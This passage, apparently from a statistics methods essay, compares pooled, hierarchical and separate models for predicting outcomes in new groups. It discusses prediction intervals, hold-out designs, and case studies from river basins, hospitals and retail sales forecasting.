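Zhang and colleagues simulated groups whose intercepts had a standard deviation of 2, with a noise standard deviation of 1, so the lowest possible expected mean squared error on a new group was 2² + 1² = 5. They fitted a hierarchical model with ten inputs and tested it on 50 new groups. The table shows the mean squared error when they added observations to the same ten groups, and when they added new groups of 20 observations each.

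| Total observations | In 10 groups | In groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.47 | 5.45 (10 groups) |
| 500 | 5.40 | 5.19 (25 groups) |
| 1,000 | 5.45 | 5.05 (50 groups) |

With ten groups, the error stops falling at about 5.4. The small rise from 5.40 to 5.45 is simulation noise. The average of ten intercepts has a variance of 4/10 = 0.4 around the population mean, and longer records from the same ten groups don't reduce it. With fifty groups, the variance is 0.08. A hospital network that wants a model for future hospitals should therefore prefer 20 patients from each of 50 hospitals to 100 from each of ten.

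Training on more groups doesn't help every model equally. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) tests predictions for the same 17 basins after training on 3 to 70 others. The study's own method improved steadily with more training basins, and its uncertainty rose sharply only when there were fewer than ten. An LSTM trained on 20 or 30 basins sometimes did worse than one trained on three.

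The estimation method matters most when there are many shared coefficients and little data. An ordinary pooled fit without group intercepts treats differences in level between groups as noise, which makes its slopes less precise. With 200 observations in ten groups and 50 inputs, Zhang and colleagues found an error of 6.97 for the ordinary fit and 5.79 for the hierarchical model. With 1,000 observations and ten inputs, the gap was less than 1%.

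An analyst can also fit each old group separately and average the predictions. Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, show that this beats a merged fit once the groups differ enough. For one normally distributed input and many studies of equal size, the threshold is τ² = σ²/((n − 2)s²), which is 0.056 at n = 20 in the running example. With τ² = 0.0225, merging is better by less than 0.0001, which is trivial next to the error both methods share.

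### An interval for the next group

A confidence interval for the average slope and a prediction interval for a new group's slope answer different questions. The usual prediction interval, from Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, is

b̄ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t comes from a t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. The table assumes an average slope of 0.2, τ̂ = 0.15 and 20 observations per group.

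| Groups | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.13 to 0.53 | −0.41 to 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.12 to 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 to 0.21 | −0.09 to 0.49 |

With 5,000 groups we know the average slope almost exactly, but a new group could still have a slope of zero or twice the average. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns that readers sometimes mistake the confidence interval for a measure of heterogeneity, when it only measures the precision of the mean. An interval for a new group's next outcome would be even wider than one for its slope, because it also has to cover the noise.

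The formula treats τ̂ as if it were nearly exact, so *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends also reporting a confidence interval for τ. In the eight coaching experiments, for example, τ̂ = 0, and the formula gives a range of about −2 to 18 points for a ninth school. If τ were 10, which those data do not rule out, the range would be about −20 to 36 points.

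Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find that the usual method for computing prediction intervals covers too few new effects when there are few studies. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) reports substantial undercoverage for such methods in simulations with five or ten studies. A bootstrap method can keep average coverage near 95% with as few as three studies, but Mátrai and colleagues stress that this is an average over many meta-analyses. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all of the true effects and some cover far fewer than 95%, and a reader with one published interval can't tell which kind it is.

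These intervals also assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution. Conformal methods avoid that assumption by setting the width of a new group's interval from the model's errors on old groups. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends them to new groups that already have a few observations. However, conformal methods need more groups. If each old group counts as one draw, a finite 95% interval requires at least 19 old groups.

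### What descriptors add

Measured traits lower the floor by predicting part of a new group's coefficients. If the distance to the nearest rival explains two thirds of τ², only the other third stays in the floor. However, the analyst must estimate the trait's effect from the N old groups, which adds more prediction error for new groups than for known ones. The table extends the earlier example with 50 groups and 20 observations in each, and assumes normally distributed traits.

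| How slopes can differ | Squared error, known groups | Squared error, new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| With a trait that explains two thirds of τ² | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| With 20 irrelevant traits | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| Freely, with an indicator for each group | 0.050 | no prediction |

Twenty useless traits more than triple the error for new groups, and do far less harm for groups the model was trained on. With so many traits, the model can partly memorise which group is which, but this doesn't help it predict outcomes for a new group.

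Better descriptors can help a good deal. *Basin2Vec* (2026) replaced the usual fixed descriptors of river basins with learned ones and improved flow predictions for unseen basins, including those with the worst predictions.

Descriptors are much less reliable when the new groups lie outside the range of the old ones. Suppose the chain's shops are 1 to 5 km from a rival, and the price slope weakens steadily from −14 at 1 km to −10 at 5 km. A straight line through these slopes gives +5 for a new shop 20 km from any rival, which would mean that higher prices sell more coffee. Boosted trees would keep the slope near −10, because they predict constant values beyond the range of their training data. That is safer but still a guess. Behrens and colleagues point out that when sites have no comparable patients, nobody can tell a real difference between the sites from an extrapolation error.

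*EvoBench* (2026) tests this case by sorting basins into six clusters with similar attributes and leaving out one cluster at a time. An ordinary LSTM's NSE fell from 0.674 on basins in the training data to 0.484 on the left-out clusters. The descriptor-driven entity-aware LSTM scored lower than the ordinary LSTM on basins in the training data, at 0.633, but higher on the left-out clusters, at 0.529.

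### The first local data

Once a new group supplies data, some of its coefficients can be estimated quickly. A single week of sales at €4 would cut the expected squared error for the fourth coffee shop from roughly 540 to a little over 30, because the noise is small compared with the differences in level. Estimating the shop's slope takes far more data, with a break-even point of 44 observations in the running example.

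In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) measure the value of outside data by how many local patients' data could replace it. They used nine intensive-care databases from three continents to predict outcomes including a blood marker of kidney function 24 hours ahead. For a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients matched one trained on about 300,000 patients from six other databases, most of which exclude children.

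They distinguish three stages by the number of local patients. With very few, the outside model works best unchanged. With more, it works best refitted on the local data, which in the linear case means pulling the local coefficients towards the outside ones. With many, a purely local model does as well or better. The stages follow the same logic as the weights in partial pooling.

### Three ways to hold out data

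An analyst can hold out random rows, later periods or whole groups. Each choice answers a different question.

| Held out | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | How well does the model fill gaps in known groups' records? | Training rows lie right next to test rows |
| Later periods | How well does the model forecast known groups? | The score says little about new groups |
| Whole groups | How well does the model predict for a new group? | Groups may share shocks in the same period |

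When observations close in time resemble each other, testing on randomly chosen rows can make any model look more accurate than it is. This favors pooled models in particular when a shock affects many groups at once. For example, if a heatwave lowers coffee sales everywhere and the test rows are a random tenth of the data, a pooled model with an indicator for each week can learn the heatwave's effect from other shops' sales that week. A real forecast can't use those sales because the week hasn't happened yet.

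Holding out later periods is the right way to choose between pooled and separate models for known groups, because it tests both kinds of model on data from after their training period. But it overstates how well a pooled model will perform on new groups. The overstatement is tiny for a model with one shared slope (0.023 versus 0.024 above), but it can be large for a flexible model with many descriptors.

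Leave-one-group-out testing fits the model once per group, leaving that group out and then predicting it. Fully separate models can't predict a group without its data, so the test can't compare them with a pooled model, and a good score is no reason to pool the known groups. If some groups are near copies of each other, such as two gauges on one river, the analyst should leave them out together. A model for new groups in future years needs the strictest test, on unseen groups in a later period.

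### Unseen rivers and hospitals

Lima, Deck and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran two of these tests with the same kind of network, which predicts daily river flow from simulated runoff, weather and fixed descriptors of each basin. In one test they trained on 928 basins and predicted 399 others over the same ten years. In the other they trained on all the basins and predicted the decade before the training period.

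| Training and test data | Test | Median NSE | Basins worse than their mean flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Other years | 0.60 | 8.6% |
| Worldwide | Other basins | 0.43 | 24.3% |
| United States | Other years | 0.50 | 11.3% |
| United States | Other basins | 0.43 | 20.8% |

For nearly a quarter of the unseen basins, anyone who knew the basin's mean flow could have beaten the network by predicting that mean every day. The average NSE in the remaining basins was 0.54, compared with 0.58 in the test on other years, so much of the drop in accuracy is in the basins where the network fails outright. Part of the drop comes from training on 30% fewer basins, but the unseen basins also had the advantage of being tested in the same years as the training data.

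Going from American to worldwide data improved the median for other years but not for new basins. The worldwide test also covers more varied basins, so the extra data may still have helped with new ones.

Results from hospital studies are mixed. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

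| Prediction | Sites | AUC, known sites | AUC, left-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of a respiratory infection | 7 | 0.770 | 0.684 |
| Medication discrepancies in dialysis patients | 4 | 0.701 | 0.601 |
| Death from lung cancer | 4 | 0.769 | 0.753 |

The first row comes from *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*. All seven hospitals are in one Chinese province and share a surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow, so the drop could well be larger at hospitals elsewhere. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was 2.8 times as high in the best left-out hospital as in the worst.

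The dialysis study, *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, estimated the AUC for known sites by resampling patients, a standard correction for overfitting. This lowered the AUC only from 0.723 to 0.701, while leaving out whole centres lowered it to 0.601. AUCs for individual centres ranged from 0.462 to 0.789, though some of that range is chance because each centre had only 70 to 100 patients.

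*Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* found almost no loss, even though its figure for known sites comes from the patients used to fit the model. Cancer stage probably means much the same in every hospital, whereas medication records depend on local habits.

Flexible models can lose more accuracy than simpler ones on unseen groups and still be the best choice. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* left out each of ten American hospitals in turn. The typical error rose by 8% for ARIMA and by 13% for an LSTM, but the LSTM's error was still about a third of ARIMA's.

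### Comparing pooled and separate models fairly

A comparison of pooled and separate models on known groups should give both the same inputs, as the water-storage study did with its linear models, and tune them with equal care. A pooled network with carefully chosen settings will often beat separate regressions with default ones, but that result shows little about pooling. A penalty on large coefficients especially helps separate models, because their estimates are the noisiest. Means and standard deviations for scaling should come from the training data alone.

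Tuning should use the same kind of hold-out as the final test, because settings that work best on randomly held-out rows may be too flexible for new groups. Even then, the chosen settings may not suit every new group. Londschien and colleagues left out one database at a time to tune a penalty that discourages a model from relying on relations that change between databases. The chosen strength suited databases similar to the others but was too weak for the most unusual ones.

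Pooled and separate models should be compared by the difference in their errors within each group. Suppose the mean squared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 50 groups because some groups are harder to predict. Each method's average error then has a standard error of 0.07, and an advantage of 0.02 for pooling looks like noise. But if the difference between the two methods' errors has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across groups, the average difference has a standard error of 0.007, and the same advantage is almost three standard errors from zero.

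The group is also the right unit for measuring uncertainty. With 100 test observations in each of 50 groups, there are 5,000 differences in squared error. If two differences from the same group have a correlation of just 0.05, the true standard error is 2.4 times as large as the one calculated by treating all 5,000 as independent. Shocks that hit all groups in the same week also create correlation across groups, so results from a short test period can be misleading however many groups it covers.

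The average gain from pooling should be reported with the distribution of gains and losses, including the median, the share of groups that improve and the size of the largest losses. The average alone would not have shown how many of the consumer-price forecasts got worse under pooling.

### Averages that hide errors

In September 2026, Nie, Xu and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com published *Beyond Model Ranking*. They trained pooled models on daily sales of about 31,000 products and calculated the bias separately for products with different sales patterns. Bias here is total forecast sales minus total actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. The column headings give the model and the type of error it was trained to minimise.

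| Products | Boosted trees, squared error | Transformer, squared error | Boosted trees, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3.5% | −0.4% | −8.8% |
| Regular sales | +2.2% | +1.5% | −3.0% |
| Skewed sales | +6.1% | −3.9% | −18.5% |
| Many days without sales | +11.6% | −8.2% | −38.5% |
| Highly variable sales | +26.2% | −33.0% | −68.5% |

The transformer looks almost unbiased overall, yet it underestimates highly variable products by a third. These products sell in small volumes, so they hardly affect the total. A manager who used these forecasts to order stock for them would run out regularly.

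Nie and colleagues then trained a separate model for each sales pattern, a form of clustering. For boosted trees trained on squared error, an index of how unevenly the bias is spread fell by 83%. The overall percentage error improved by only 1.3%, so overall accuracy alone would have given little reason to split the data.

Splitting made the imbalance 33% worse for boosted trees trained on absolute error. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which is zero for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days. A model trained only on such products can get closer to that median, and so further from their average sales. The choice of error measure caused this problem, and no grouping of the products would have fixed it.

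An even spread of bias isn't enough either. A simple rule based on recent sales had the most even bias of all the methods in the main comparison, but also the largest overall percentage error. This check should sort products by their sales in the training period, because even a perfect model would seem to over-forecast products picked for having many days without sales in the test period.
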